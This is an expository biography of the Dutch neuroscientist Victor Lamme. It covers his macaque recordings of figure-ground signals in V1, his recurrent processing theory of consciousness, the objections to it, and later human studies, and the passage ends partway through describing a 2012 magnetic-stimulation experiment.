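# Victor Lamme: the career and ideas of the neuroscientist behind recurrent processing theory

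## Medical training and recordings from monkey visual cortex, to 1999

Victor Lamme (born 1959) is a Dutch neuroscientist who held the chair of cognitive neuroscience at the University of Amsterdam until January 2026. His best-known idea is recurrent processing theory, according to which we see something consciously when signals run back from higher to lower visual areas. The theory grew out of recordings he made in the 1990s from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

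### V1 and the direction of signals

Signals from the eyes pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive them. A neuron in V1 responds only to a small patch of the visual scene, called its receptive field. In macaques this patch is typically about one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Within the patch, V1 neurons respond to simple features. For example, one neuron may fire strongly to a line tilted left and hardly at all to one tilted right.

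The signals go from V1 to areas V2, V3 and V4, and then to the inferotemporal and frontal cortex. Receptive fields grow larger along this route, and neurons in the higher areas respond to parts of objects or to whole objects (Papale, Williford and colleagues, 2025, *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation in a model*). Feedforward connections carry signals in this direction, and the feedforward sweep is the first fast passage of signals through them. Feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections link neurons within a single area. Recurrent processing is the exchange of signals in loops, between areas or within one, after the feedforward sweep.

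Spalek, Unnikrishnan and Di Lollo (2023), in *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, point out that wherever one brain region sends signals to another, signals also return, and that the descending fibres outnumber the ascending ones. Theories of the 1960s and 1970s mostly left out this feedback. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex whose receptive fields looked like successive stages of processing, and it was natural to place perception at the last stage. On that view, a V1 neuron signals a bit of local detail and has no further part in seeing.

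Figure-ground segregation, the separation of an object from its background, requires more than local detail. Someone looking through a drinking straw at a striped cushion on a striped sofa sees stripes but cannot tell whether they belong to the cushion or the sofa. A V1 neuron is similarly limited. Some part of the brain must combine information from many such neurons, and Lamme wanted to know whether the result shows up in V1 itself.

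### Training in Amsterdam and at MIT

Lamme trained as a physician. According to *prof. dr. V.A.F. Lamme, 1959*, his entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of professors, he took his final examination in medicine on 31 August 1988 and received his doctorate with distinction in the medical faculty on 20 October 1992. His thesis, *Localization of figure background segregation mechanisms in primate visual cortex*, addressed the subject he would study for the next decade.

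His supervisor was the vision researcher Henk Spekreijse, who remained a co-author for years afterwards. Lamme's page on Academic Tree, an online genealogy of researchers, also lists a postdoctoral period with Peter Schiller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Schiller's laboratory recorded from the visual system of awake monkeys, and Lamme's main publication with him appeared in 1996.

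### The 1995 experiment

Lamme made his name with *The neurophysiology of figure ground segregation in primary visual-cortex* (1995), for which he recorded from V1 in awake macaques as they looked at a screen filled with a texture of either short line segments or moving dots. Within a square patch, the lines had a different tilt from those around them, or the dots moved in a different direction, and only this difference made the square stand out as a figure. Lamme had trained the monkeys to make a quick eye movement towards the square, which showed that they could find it.

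The important part of the design was that the lines inside a neuron's receptive field could stay the same whether they belonged to the square or the background. In one display, for example, the receptive field contains left-tilting lines that belong to the square, and right-tilting lines surround the square. In another, the left-tilting lines in the receptive field belong to the background, and a square of right-tilting lines is somewhere else on the screen. A cell that signalled only the local feature would respond the same way to both displays.

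The response to figure and background was the same only at first. Almost every cell responded significantly more strongly when the lines in its receptive field belonged to the figure, but this extra activity began 30 to 40 milliseconds after the cell started responding. In *Integration*, part of a later review of his work, Lamme writes that the two responses diverge about 100 milliseconds after the texture appears. This effect is called contextual modulation, a change in a neuron's response caused by what lies outside its receptive field.

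Physiologists already knew that a cell's surroundings can influence it, so the cells might only have been reacting to a nearby edge. Lamme tested this by placing the receptive field at many positions relative to the square. The enhancement was present across the whole square and disappeared when the receptive field lay even just outside it. A mechanism for detecting edges should respond on both sides of the edge, so *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex* rejects simple lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress one another, as the explanation. The strength of the effect was also unrelated to a cell's preference for orientation or direction, or to the size of its receptive field, so the effect did not come from a special class of figure-detecting cells. Ordinary V1 neurons first responded to the local lines, and a little later their activity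 also depended on what those lines were part of.

### Depth, anaesthesia and the order of events

Work at MIT extended the finding from differences in tilt or motion to other cues. Zipser, Lamme and Schiller (1996), in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex*, kept the texture over the receptive field constant and defined the figure by colour, luminance, orientation or disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that gives depth. All four cues produced the modulation, which spanned a region 8 to 10 degrees in diameter, compared with about one degree for the receptive field.

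The four macaques in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex* also saw displays that separated the image from the percept. In one, each eye received a textured square, but the line orientations were opposite in the two eyes. When fused, the images formed a field of small crosses in which the square was no longer visible, and the modulation vanished, although each eye's image still contained a figure. Another display used depth to make the same patch of texture appear either as a square floating in front of a moat or as background visible through a frame. The V1 response was larger when the patch was the figure. A mechanism that compares neighbouring line orientations would have trouble explaining both results. The modulation again appeared late, 80 to 100 milliseconds after stimulus onset, a delay that Zipser and colleagues described as "potentially allowing" feedback from areas beyond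 V1.

If the late activity depends on a different process from the early response, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998) describes such an attempt. Lamme and his co-workers used implanted electrodes to record the combined firing of several neurons at a time in awake monkeys, then repeated the recordings under anaesthesia. The figure-ground signal disappeared, but the receptive fields' tuning for orientation and direction of motion did not change.

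This clean dissociation rules out the idea that the figure-ground signal is just another aspect of a cell's tuning. It tells us less about the route the signal takes, because an anaesthetic acts on the whole brain and could weaken horizontal connections as well as feedback. Some contextual effects survive anaesthesia. According to *Integration*, these are mostly short-range interactions that reach barely beyond the receptive field, whereas effects that reflect the layout of the whole scene appear only in awake animals.

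In 1999 Lamme and his colleagues showed that V1 neurons respond to texture elements, boundaries and surfaces at different times. According to Spalek and colleagues' rounded figures, the neurons distinguish the orientation of the lines about 40 milliseconds after the display appears. About 40 milliseconds later they respond more strongly at the boundary of the square, and after roughly another 40 milliseconds the enhancement covers its surface. A cell with one fixed receptive field thus carries different information at different moments, which a strict assembly-line model of vision does not allow.

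### Why the results pointed to feedback

The case for feedback rested on timing and reach. By 100 milliseconds, the feedforward sweep has had time to reach the higher areas, where receptive fields are large enough to cover the whole square, and signals have had time to return. Horizontal connections look less suitable. Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010) review the anatomy in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*. They note that horizontal connections extend at most about 4.5 millimetres from a cell in monkey V1, while contextual suppression comes from regions 4 to 7 millimetres in size, and that the fibres conduct at only 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second. Feedback fibres spread widely and conduct at about 3 to 10 metres per second.

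Lamme later pointed out a weakness in the argument from timing. Feedback fibres are about as fast as feedforward ones, so their speed does not explain why the signal is late. If anything, slow horizontal fibres would explain the delay more easily. Horizontal connections also join cells with similar orientation preferences, most strongly when their receptive fields lie in a line, which would suit them to grouping similar elements.

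The most direct evidence came from removing the supposed source of the feedback. Lamme's group removed by suction all or part of a belt of higher visual areas, including V3, V4 and the motion area MT (V5), and left V1 and V2 in place. Before the operation, V1 activity rose first at the boundary of the figure, and the enhancement then filled in the interior. After the operation, the boundary signal remained, but the enhancement in the centre had gone. *Integration* presents this as evidence that horizontal connections, or loops between V1 and V2, handle the boundary, while the interior depends on feedback from higher areas. This is stronger evidence than the anaesthesia result because it singles out particular areas, although such a large and permanent lesion may have effects other than the loss of feedback.

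Temporary interventions gave more mixed results. Jean-Michel Hupé and colleagues cooled MT, which slows or silences its neurons, and found weaker responses in V1, V2 and V3. Spalek and colleagues, who favour feedback, stress that activity in the lower areas fell by as much as 95 per cent. But the cooling affected the early part of the response, and the displays relied more on contrast than on long-range grouping, so the result does not readily apply to Lamme's late signal. In a separate study, Hupé's group inactivated V2 with a drug and found no change in short- and medium-range contextual effects in V1.

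### Objections to the figure-ground signal

In 2001, Andrew Rossi, Robert Desimone and Leslie Ungerleider challenged Lamme's 1995 finding that V1 responses are enhanced across the whole figure. In their macaques, responses increased only when the figure was about as small as the receptive field, around one degree. The boundary of such a small figure is always close by, so their result suggests a local reaction to a change in orientation rather than a signal that covers surfaces. A difference in attention seems unlikely to explain the conflicting results, because Rossi and colleagues saw the same thing in monkeys that were only fixating and in monkeys performing a texture segregation task.

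Alternatively, the brain may identify the figure much sooner, at its edges. Hong Zhou and colleagues reported in 2000 that many neurons respond more strongly to an edge when the figure lies on one particular side of it, even though the edge itself looks the same, a property called border ownership. Supèr and colleagues put the share of neurons selective for contour borders at 18 per cent in V1 and 59 per cent in V2. Border-ownership signals emerge less than 25 milliseconds after the response begins and are nearly independent of the size of the surface, according to *Cortical Dynamics of Figure-Ground Separation*. The late enhancement inside the figure might therefore result from other cells having already distinguished figure from ground. That would make it less important for segregation, but it would not explain how the border-ownership cells get their information. They also need information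 from outside their receptive fields, which fast feedback from a nearby area could supply.

Hans Supèr, who had worked with Lamme on several of the monkey studies, built a simulation with colleagues that had no feedback. It has three layers of spiking neurons, with signals going only upwards. Its input comes in two separate maps, one for the orientation of the figure's lines and one for that of the background's. Each neuron in the middle layer receives excitation from the neuron directly below it and inhibition from every active neuron in the same map of the first layer.

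A small figure activates few neurons in its map, so the inhibition is weak and those neurons keep firing. The larger background activates many neurons, which together produce enough inhibition to silence themselves, leaving only the figure active. The third layer then combines neighbouring neurons, one with a positive and one with a negative sign, to produce border ownership. Segregation takes about 5 milliseconds and still works when the contrast of the input falls by 80 per cent.

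This shows that a feedforward network can separate a figure from its background, at least for simple textures, but not that V1 does it this way. In the model, the whole figure appears at once, without the spread from boundary to interior that Lamme recorded. The network also cannot detect local borders, and it receives the two orientations already sorted into separate maps. I find it hard to see how the model would explain the anaesthesia result, unless the drug disabled the feedforward inhibition and left the tuning intact.

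Supèr's reading of the lesion study is more awkward for Lamme. Monkeys without the higher areas had impaired figure-ground perception but could still detect the textured figures. Supèr and colleagues infer that some segmentation happens without feedback from those areas, but the boundary signal survived the lesion and may have been enough for detection. They conclude that figure-ground organization has a feedforward component in addition to feedback, which is a milder claim than the model might suggest.

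Part of this disagreement comes from using one name for several effects. Surround suppression can start within a few milliseconds of a cell's first response, too early for signals to have taken a long route through the higher areas, and *Integration* accepts that some contextual effects do not depend on feedback. Lamme's claim concerns the late enhancement of the figure's interior, so evidence about fast suppression has little bearing on it.

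### Later recordings

Matthew Self and colleagues tested the division of labour in 2013 by recording from the different layers of monkey V1 at the same time. The layers help distinguish feedforward input, which arrives mainly in the middle layer of the cortex, layer 4, from feedback, which mostly ends above and below it. The team found activity related to the texture, the borders and the figure, with the figure signal strongest in the superficial and deep layers, where one would expect feedback. Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues (2018) summarise the sequence from this and related work in *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse*. The initial response depends mainly on AMPA receptors, which pass on fast excitation. Extra activity then appears at the edges, in the upper layers. The last phase fills in the figure, depends on slower-acting NMDA receptors, and needs feedback from higher areas.

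For monkeys, I think this largely supports Lamme, with the boundary as the main exception. The layer profile doesn't settle the question by itself, because the thalamus also sends some fibres directly to the deep layers of V1. *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex* mentions this as one possible reason why its brain scans of people showed the strongest top-down signal near the surface of V1 but not in its deep layers. Another is that the scans mostly reflect the input to neurons, while the electrodes in the monkeys measured their firing.

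Attention accounts for only part of the effect. Jasper Poort and colleagues trained monkeys either to detect textured squares or to ignore them and trace a curve. In their data, as Papale and colleagues present them, V1 first responds briefly, then responds more strongly to the figure than to the background, and later increases its response when the animal attends to the figure.

Papale's group also built a model that is almost the reverse of Supèr's. Feedback in it can only scale a response that feedforward input has already produced:

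b = max(0, a(z + β))

Here a is the activity of a feedforward unit, z is the feedback from the next area up, β is a learned constant and b is the resulting activity. If a is zero, feedback cannot make b positive. After training on images of digits and textured squares, the network's V1 units responded more to figures than to backgrounds. This difference appeared after a delay, because the signal first had to travel up the network and back. Two very different models can therefore produce a figure-ground signal, and only with recordings and interventions can researchers determine which one resembles the brain.

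Some of that work has moved to mice, in which researchers have better tools for switching particular circuits on and off. Schnabel and colleagues trained mice, using strawberry milkshake as a reward, to pick out a striped circle on a background of perpendicular stripes. In separate recordings from four awake mice, V1 responded more to the figure than to the background, and most strongly at the figure's edge. V1 responded even when the figure was a plain grey disc large enough that the receptive field contained no pattern, which is hard to explain if feedback only multiplies existing responses. The extra activity seemed to come from inputs to the upper layers.

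It is less certain that mice solve the problem the way monkeys do. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* cautions that the mouse studies relied on differences in texture, which an animal can detect without treating the patch as an object. Primates can also pick out a moving object, whatever its texture, from the way its edges cover and uncover the background.

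## Work with Pieter Roelfsema and the theory of consciousness, 1998–2006

The textured squares in Lamme's early experiments stood out from their background at a glance, but picking out many objects in a cluttered scene takes attention. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist who worked with Lamme and Spekreijse at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam, led the work on this harder case, studying whether V1 neurons also take part when an animal has to work out which pieces of a scene belong together. Lamme brought his experience of recording from awake monkeys and the finding that a V1 neuron's late response depends on what lies outside its receptive field.

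### Mentally tracing a curve

Their experiment appeared in *Nature* in 1998. Two macaques looked at a small circle in the middle of a screen, and after 300 milliseconds two curves and two red circles appeared. One curve ran from the central circle to a red one. The other ended at the second red circle but stopped short of the centre. The monkey had to keep its eyes still for another 600 milliseconds, until the central circle disappeared, and then look at the red circle on the connected curve. A correct choice earned it apple juice. Because the monkey could not follow the curve with its eyes, it had to trace it mentally.

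A small change near the central circle switched which curve was the connected one, while the piece of line inside a neuron's receptive field stayed the same. Neurons at the typical recording site in V1 fired about 31 per cent more when their piece of line belonged to the target curve. They first responded to the line after 35 milliseconds, but the extra activity began only at 235 milliseconds, well after the figure-ground signal in the earlier experiments.

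Tiny eye movements could have produced such a difference by shifting the receptive fields along the line. The researchers therefore discarded trials with these movements and matched the rest for gaze position. The size of the effect barely changed.

The monkeys' attention had selected a whole object, and the effect reached the first area of the visual cortex. Neurons responding to three different segments of the target curve increased their firing at the same time. Psychologists often compare attention to a spotlight that lights up one region at a time, but a round spotlight could not have covered the whole target curve without also catching parts of its rival. In another version the two curves could cross, and the extra activity followed the target through the crossing.

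Earlier experiments on people had shown that tracing takes longer for longer curves. Roelfsema and Lamme took the delay in V1 as a measure of how long attention takes to reach each segment. They suggested that horizontal connections within V1 help spread the signal. The result was therefore evidence for recurrent processing, but not specifically for feedback from higher areas.

### Two modes of vision

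Two years later the two men combined their findings in a review, *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000). They compared how soon neurons in different areas respond to a new image and concluded that activity reaches many visual areas very quickly. Lamme later put the time at about 10 milliseconds per level and 100 to 150 milliseconds for the whole brain in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*. The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch gives similar figures in *A new low*, writing that the feedforward sweep reaches the highest visual areas after about 100 milliseconds and the prefrontal cortex after about 150.

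During the sweep, neurons can respond selectively to motion, depth, colour, shape and even faces from their first impulses, and the sweep can also prepare a movement. But a V1 neuron keeps firing after the sweep has passed. The figure-ground recordings had shown that what it responds to then changes, so the same cell takes part in two successive processes.

Lamme and Roelfsema proposed that the feedforward sweep detects combinations of features for which the brain already has dedicated wiring, such as the arrangement of eyes and mouth in a face. Recurrent processing, in their account, handles groupings for which the brain could not have dedicated neurons in advance, such as which stretches of cable in a tangle belong to the same lamp.

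The review extended the distinction to awareness, but in much more cautious terms than Lamme later used. According to its summary, the sweep is "probably incapable" of producing visual awareness, and recurrent processing is necessary "in many cases" before a stimulus can enter consciousness.

### The figures that monkeys missed

Monkeys sometimes overlook even a conspicuous figure. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme compared V1 activity when the animals saw a figure with activity when they missed it. On missed trials, only the late part of the response, more than 100 milliseconds after the figure appeared, was weaker.

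Before this result, physiologists could tell from the late signal whether a neuron's receptive field lay on a figure or on the background. The result showed that the signal also varied with whether the monkey detected the figure. If a figure can set off the first response in V1 and still go unseen, that response isn't enough for seeing, and the late activity may be what is missing.

The sessions also included catch trials, which had no figure. When the researchers added more of these, the monkeys became more reluctant to report a figure, and the late signal appeared even on trials when they failed to report one. *Two distinct modes* concludes that the signal belongs to a perceptual stage, between purely sensory processing and the decision or movement.

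A monkey cannot describe its experience, however, so in these experiments "seen" means that the animal made the right eye movement. When the late signal and the eye movement do not match, researchers must judge which is the better guide to what the monkey saw, and Lamme chose the signal.

### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme linked awareness to recurrent processing in *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Awareness* (2000) and developed the idea over the next six years. *Why visual attention and awareness are different* (2003) rejects the common practice of equating awareness with attention. Lamme proposed separate definitions for the two and concluded that awareness has more in common with memory than with attention. In June 2006 the subject had its own symposium at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and the programme lists Lamme among the speakers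 (ASSC, 2006).

The theory relies on a distinction the philosopher Ned Block made in the 1990s. Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, whether or not one can report it. Access consciousness is having information available for report, reasoning and deliberate action. The two normally occur together, so someone who sees a red bus can also say so. Lamme thinks that they can separate and that they depend on different brain processes.

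His scheme has four cases, depending on whether signals pass through the brain once or circulate in loops, and whether they stay in sensory areas or reach the frontal and motor areas.

| | Shallow: sensory areas only | Deep: frontal and motor areas too |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedforward sweep only** | A masked image that the person ignores. No experience. | A masked image that still influences the person's response. No experience. |
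| **Recurrent processing** | A visible image outside the focus of attention. Phenomenal consciousness without access. | A visible image that the person attends to. Phenomenal and access consciousness. |

Masking makes a briefly shown image invisible by showing another right after it. According to Lamme, the sweep from the first image still goes through, but the second image disrupts the loops that would have followed. Nearly everyone in the field accepts that masked images can influence behaviour without awareness, and that people experience what they attend to and report. Researchers disagree about whether a person experiences anything during a shallow loop, when recurrent processing stays within the visual areas and the person reports nothing.

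### Experience without the frontal cortex

Lamme argues that reports are a poor guide to experience, using the example of patients whose surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. Such a patient will deny seeing an object on the left, because the right hemisphere, which processes it, cannot speak. Yet the patient can draw the object with the left hand. It would be odd to conclude that the right hemisphere has no visual experience just because it cannot speak. Lamme suspects that researchers make a similar mistake when they study attention and memory, since people may experience something but fail to report it because they did not attend to it or have already forgotten it.

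Lamme does accept some denials of seeing, such as those of people with blindsight. Damage to V1 leaves them unable to see part of their visual field, although they can often guess correctly what is there, and directing attention to that region does not restore sight. In contrast, a person can usually notice an unattended object as soon as attention shifts to it, so Lamme allows neural evidence to decide whether the person saw it before then.

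Lamme starts from a point on which everyone agrees, that people have an experience they can report when loops include both visual and frontoparietal areas (the frontal and parietal regions involved in attention). Either the frontoparietal activity or the recurrence could be essential to that experience. Masked images can briefly activate neurons in frontal areas without any awareness, so activity there is not sufficient. Lamme sees no reason why frontal neurons should be special, and concludes that the recurrence is essential.

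This doesn't quite follow. The masking results show that a brief sweep of activity through the frontal cortex is not enough for awareness, but a critic can accept all of Lamme's data and still hold that awareness requires loops that include the frontal cortex.

Lamme also uses learning to argue for the link between recurrent processing and consciousness. Many synapses change their strength when the neurons on both sides are active together, as they are in a loop. Recurrent processing should therefore leave a trace in the brain, while a feedforward sweep leaves little or none. He cites Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, since integration also needs strong mutual connections. The argument from learning is only suggestive, because the cerebellum learns too, yet Lamme follows Tononi in holding that it lacks the right kind of interaction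 for consciousness.

He then suggests, more radically, that we could define consciousness as recurrent processing. Science has revised everyday categories before, for example by classifying dolphins as mammals and sodium as a metal. A neural definition would let researchers look for consciousness in animals and in people under anaesthesia or in a coma, without relying on their behaviour. It also predicts that learning should follow the colour a person experiences rather than the physical wavelength of the light, even when the person cannot report what they have learned.

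Lamme said he was defending the approach and did not claim that his definition was ultimately correct. But if recurrent processing is consciousness by definition, a person's sincere statement that they saw nothing can never count against the theory. Only indirect evidence, such as a test of the prediction about colour and learning, could do so.

### The global workspace alternative

Global workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have developed for the brain, holds that information becomes conscious when a frontoparietal network makes it widely available to other systems, such as those for memory and speech. Lamme links this stage only to access, not to experience. In 2006 Dehaene's group classed local recurrent processing as "preconscious" and doubted that science could establish whether such a state involves any experience. Lamme thought that it could,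 if researchers gave neural evidence the same weight as behaviour. The two camps disagree about which stage brings experience, but they agree on much of the sequence. *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) still divides perception into a feedforward sweep, a stage of loops within the sensory system and a later stage that brings in frontal, parietal and cingulate areas.

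### Is recurrence necessary, or sufficient?

Some of the best evidence that recurrence is necessary comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disturbs a small region of the brain with a magnetic pulse. Stimulating the motion area MT makes people see a moving flash. In 2001 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh found that the flash disappears if a second pulse disrupts V1 about 25 milliseconds later. Because the activity started in MT, the higher area, V1 apparently had to receive a signal back from it for people to see the flash. Kozuch treats this as the main study supporting Lamme's theory. He also cites earlier work in which a pulse over the back of the head, 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appears, stops people from seeing it. Some researchers object that pulses at such times could still interfere with the feedforward signal.

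*Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a commentary on Lamme's work, agrees with him that attention and consciousness are separate but challenges his claim that recurrent processing is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. People may consciously take in the gist of a scene, such as that it shows a beach, from the feedforward sweep alone, in which case recurrence is not necessary. Recordings during perceptual suppression, when an image in front of the eyes drops out of awareness, show recurrent processing in the visual cortex for objects that the viewer cannot see, in which case recurrence is not sufficient either.

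The point about gist is difficult to test because recurrent processing begins in each area shortly after the feedforward sweep arrives, and has been running for some time before anyone reports seeing a beach. A quick judgement shows that the sweep carried enough information for the answer, but not whether the experience came before or after recurrent processing began. Lamme's supporters therefore cannot use ordinary viewing to prove that it came after.

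Suppression is the more serious problem, because the theory has no obvious way to explain recurrent processing without experience. Lamme can appeal to unreported experience when someone's attention is elsewhere, but that reply is much less plausible when a person is watching for an image and says it has vanished.

Kozuch answers that the brain's response to unseen images is usually too weak to show that loops have formed. In one study of binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and awareness alternates between them, the suppressed image produced only about 10 per cent as much activity as the visible one in parts of the visual cortex. When Dehaene's group masked written words, frontoparietal activity fell to 5 per cent of its level for visible words, but activity in visual areas also fell, to between 9 and 19 per cent. These figures show that the frontal response is not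 the only one that weakens when an image is unseen. However, a weak signal does not rule out loops, and brain scans of this kind do not measure recurrence directly.

### Kozuch's revised theory

Kozuch proposes a narrower revision of Lamme's theory that covers only simple visual content, such as brightness, colour, shape and motion, and leaves aside the experience of recognising something as a dog. In this version, simple content is conscious if and only if loops between early and mid-level visual areas represent it "in the right way". The early areas may include V2 as well as V1, since TMS over V2 can also prevent people from seeing an image.

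The qualification "the right way" leaves room for discoveries, such as a minimum time that a loop has to last. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that an unconscious loop was the wrong kind. The revision would be stronger if it specified the right kind of loop before the next experiment.

Evidence from people with damage to V1 led to a further concession, which kept the claim about recurrence but gave up the claim that V1 must always take part. Some patients who are blind in half of their visual field still notice fast movement there, although they describe it as having no shape or colour. One such patient, known as GY, saw nothing when experimenters applied TMS over MT on the damaged side, but saw a moving flash in his blind field when they stimulated MT on both sides. Kozuch infers that experience normally requires V1, but that help from elsewhere,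 such as the other hemisphere, can occasionally start a loop without it.

### The unfolding argument

A more abstract objection would apply however these experiments turned out. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), in *The Unfolding Argument*, start from a mathematical fact: for any network with loops, there is a feedforward network that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. A small example shows how. Suppose that a recurrent network receives an input x₁ and then an input x₂, and that its state at the second step depends on its state at the first:

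h₁ = f(Wx₁)

h₂ = f(Wx₂ + Uh₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the states of the same units at two moments, W is the strength of the input connections, U is the strength of the feedback and f is the units' response function. Two sets of units can replace the loop. The first computes h₁ and passes it forward to the second, which computes h₂. Longer sequences need more sets, but no signal has to go back.

Suppose that a recurrent system reports seeing an image and losing sight of it under a mask. Its unfolded equivalent, a feedforward network, would give the same reports. According to recurrent processing theory, only the recurrent system is conscious, but no experiment based on inputs and outputs could reveal the difference. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, conclude that theories of this type are "either false or outside the realm of science". They mainly criticise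 Tononi's theory, but they also name Lamme's.

The argument's weak point is its restriction to inputs and outputs, which critics have identified as the premise it depends on. Researchers can also look inside the system, and a recording from V1 would quickly distinguish a brain with loops from one without. Lamme rejected the premise in 2006, long before anyone used it against him, when he asked that neural and behavioural evidence count equally.

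That does not fully solve the problem. Recordings can establish that a system has loops, but to learn that loops go with experience, scientists must at some point rely on people's reports. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) press this point, mainly against Tononi, in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that if consciousness depends on a structure that makes no difference to what a system does, we cannot trust even reports about our own experience. Lamme has a partial answer, since he begins with ordinary cases in which reports and neural evidence agree and only then extends the rule to disputed ones. But this extension is an inference about brains like ours, so it gives much weaker grounds for judging whether an unfolded network that behaves exactly as we do is conscious.

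The 2018 version of the argument adds that the knee-jerk reflex runs through a loop without any consciousness. The reflex is not a counterexample to Lamme's theory, which concerns loops in sensory areas of the cortex, though it would refute a theory that every loop is conscious. Lamme does need to explain what is special about the cortex.

### Later tests

In 2012 Matthew Self, Roelfsema and their colleagues blocked particular receptors in monkey V1 to separate feedforward from recurrent processing. They found that the late figure signal depended on NMDA receptors, which fit Lamme's theory well. In 2006 he had suggested that these receptors, which also contribute to learning, might connect consciousness to events at the molecular level. But the drugs acted on only a small part of V1, so their effect on the signal is weak evidence about what the monkeys experienced.

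Studies of people bear more directly on perception. Schnabel and colleagues cite TMS work suggesting that disrupting the late phase of activity in early visual cortex interferes with seeing a figure. *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* (2013) reports that ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, also impairs the integration of visual features. But ketamine acts throughout the brain, so the impairment may not come from the visual cortex.

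Recent studies have measured the timing of recurrent processing. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combined masking with functional brain scans and EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Recurrent processing began to affect early visual cortex at around 100 milliseconds and a higher area, the lateral occipital cortex, at about 175 and 300 milliseconds. There it shifted the response towards more complex features. *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex* (2026) links recurrent activity in early visual cortex between 100 and 150 milliseconds to success in binding features together. It also discusses an earlier masking study in which activity at about 110 milliseconds correlated with awareness, while attention affected V1 only after 200 milliseconds. This order resembles the one in Lamme's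 monkeys, where the figure-ground signal came well before the curve-tracing signal.

These findings support Lamme's account of what recurrent processing does and when. The shallow loop remains the difficult case. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) compared masking with the attentional blink, in which someone who has just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images misses a second. The researchers matched the two conditions so that people did equally badly in both. Feedforward processing did not differ between them, but local recurrent processing was much better preserved during the blink than under masking. Between 140 and 250 milliseconds after the image appeared, EEG signals carried more information during the blink than under masking about how the image's parts lined up and about the illusion they formed.

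Lamme had classed the attentional blink as a case of local recurrence without report, and the result favours that view. It conflicts with Kozuch's suggestion, made in defence of the theory, that loops fail to form when people miss the target. Dehaene's side can accept the result, since a late bottleneck that blocks access to the workspace would also leave the visual loops intact. The experiment cannot show whether people briefly experienced the targets they missed.

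## The Amsterdam chair and experiments on people, 2002–2020

Most of Lamme's evidence for recurrent processing theory came from monkeys, which cannot say what they see. On 1 February 2002 he became full professor of cognitive neuroscience in the psychology department of the University of Amsterdam, where he could test people. The university's register lists the post under the special title of Van der Leeuw chair.

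### Away with psychology

Lamme gave his inaugural lecture on 26 January 2004, exactly 22 years before he left the chair. He had just joined a psychology department, and he titled the lecture *Weg met de psychologie!* ("Away with psychology!"). The university published it as a 28-page booklet, and an article with the same title appeared that year in the Dutch journal of psychology.

Lamme already equated consciousness with recurrent processing in the lecture, according to the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who debated him in an Amsterdam theatre that May. In 2006 Lamme objected that researchers treat introspection and behaviour as the gold standard and then look for brain activity to match. Such a search cannot correct the psychological categories if they are wrong.

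Lokhorst (2004), in *Kan het bewustzijn empirisch onderzocht worden?* (Can consciousness be studied empirically?), agreed that experiments can tell us much about consciousness but thought that recurrent processing could at most be necessary for it. He argued that it cannot be sufficient because every animal with a nervous system has it. He also pointed out that nobody can be aware that something is true when it is false, so awareness of a fact depends partly on the world outside the head. His other example was a person who is irritated when two people kiss and only later realises that he or she was in love with one of them. Lokhorst argued that this realisation requires more than recurrent processing.

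The last two objections concern knowing that something is true. Lamme's theory is about sensations such as seeing red, which a person can have even in a hallucination. The point about animals applies to the theory, but Lamme has since accepted much of what follows from it, allowing that the basic mechanism of experience may extend as far as insects.

### Edges and surfaces in the human brain

Steven Scholte helped Lamme move from studying monkeys to studying people. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Scene Segmentation* (2003), under Spekreijse and Lamme, and became an assistant professor in the psychology department the following year. According to his University of Amsterdam page, he had studied philosophy, biology and psychology. He later headed an MRI centre at the university and founded the market research company Neurensics, in which Lamme was also involved, according to the same page.

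The monkey recordings had suggested that V1 marks the edges of a figure first and its surface later. Scholte, Lamme and two colleagues used EEG and functional MRI to look for the same order in people, and reported the results in *Feedforward and recurrent processing in scene segmentation* (2008). Signals related to edges appeared in early visual cortex after about 92 milliseconds and then spread to higher areas. Signals related to surfaces appeared first in the temporal lobe, after about 112 milliseconds, and only later in early visual cortex.

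Feedback would produce this reversed order. But the late activity in early visual cortex could still have been a by-product, with the necessary processing taking place in higher areas. To find out, researchers had to interrupt the late activity.

Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012), in *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, did this with magnetic stimulation. Their participants looked at a screen full of tiny black and white dots. For 33 milliseconds the dots moved, and people had to say which of three patterns they had seen:

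- In the homogeneous pattern, all the dots moved in the same direction.
- In the frame, a square band of dots moved differently from the dots inside and outside it, so that an empty frame seemed to hover over the background.
- In the stack, the dots inside the band moved in a third direction, so that a small square seemed to lie on top of a larger one.

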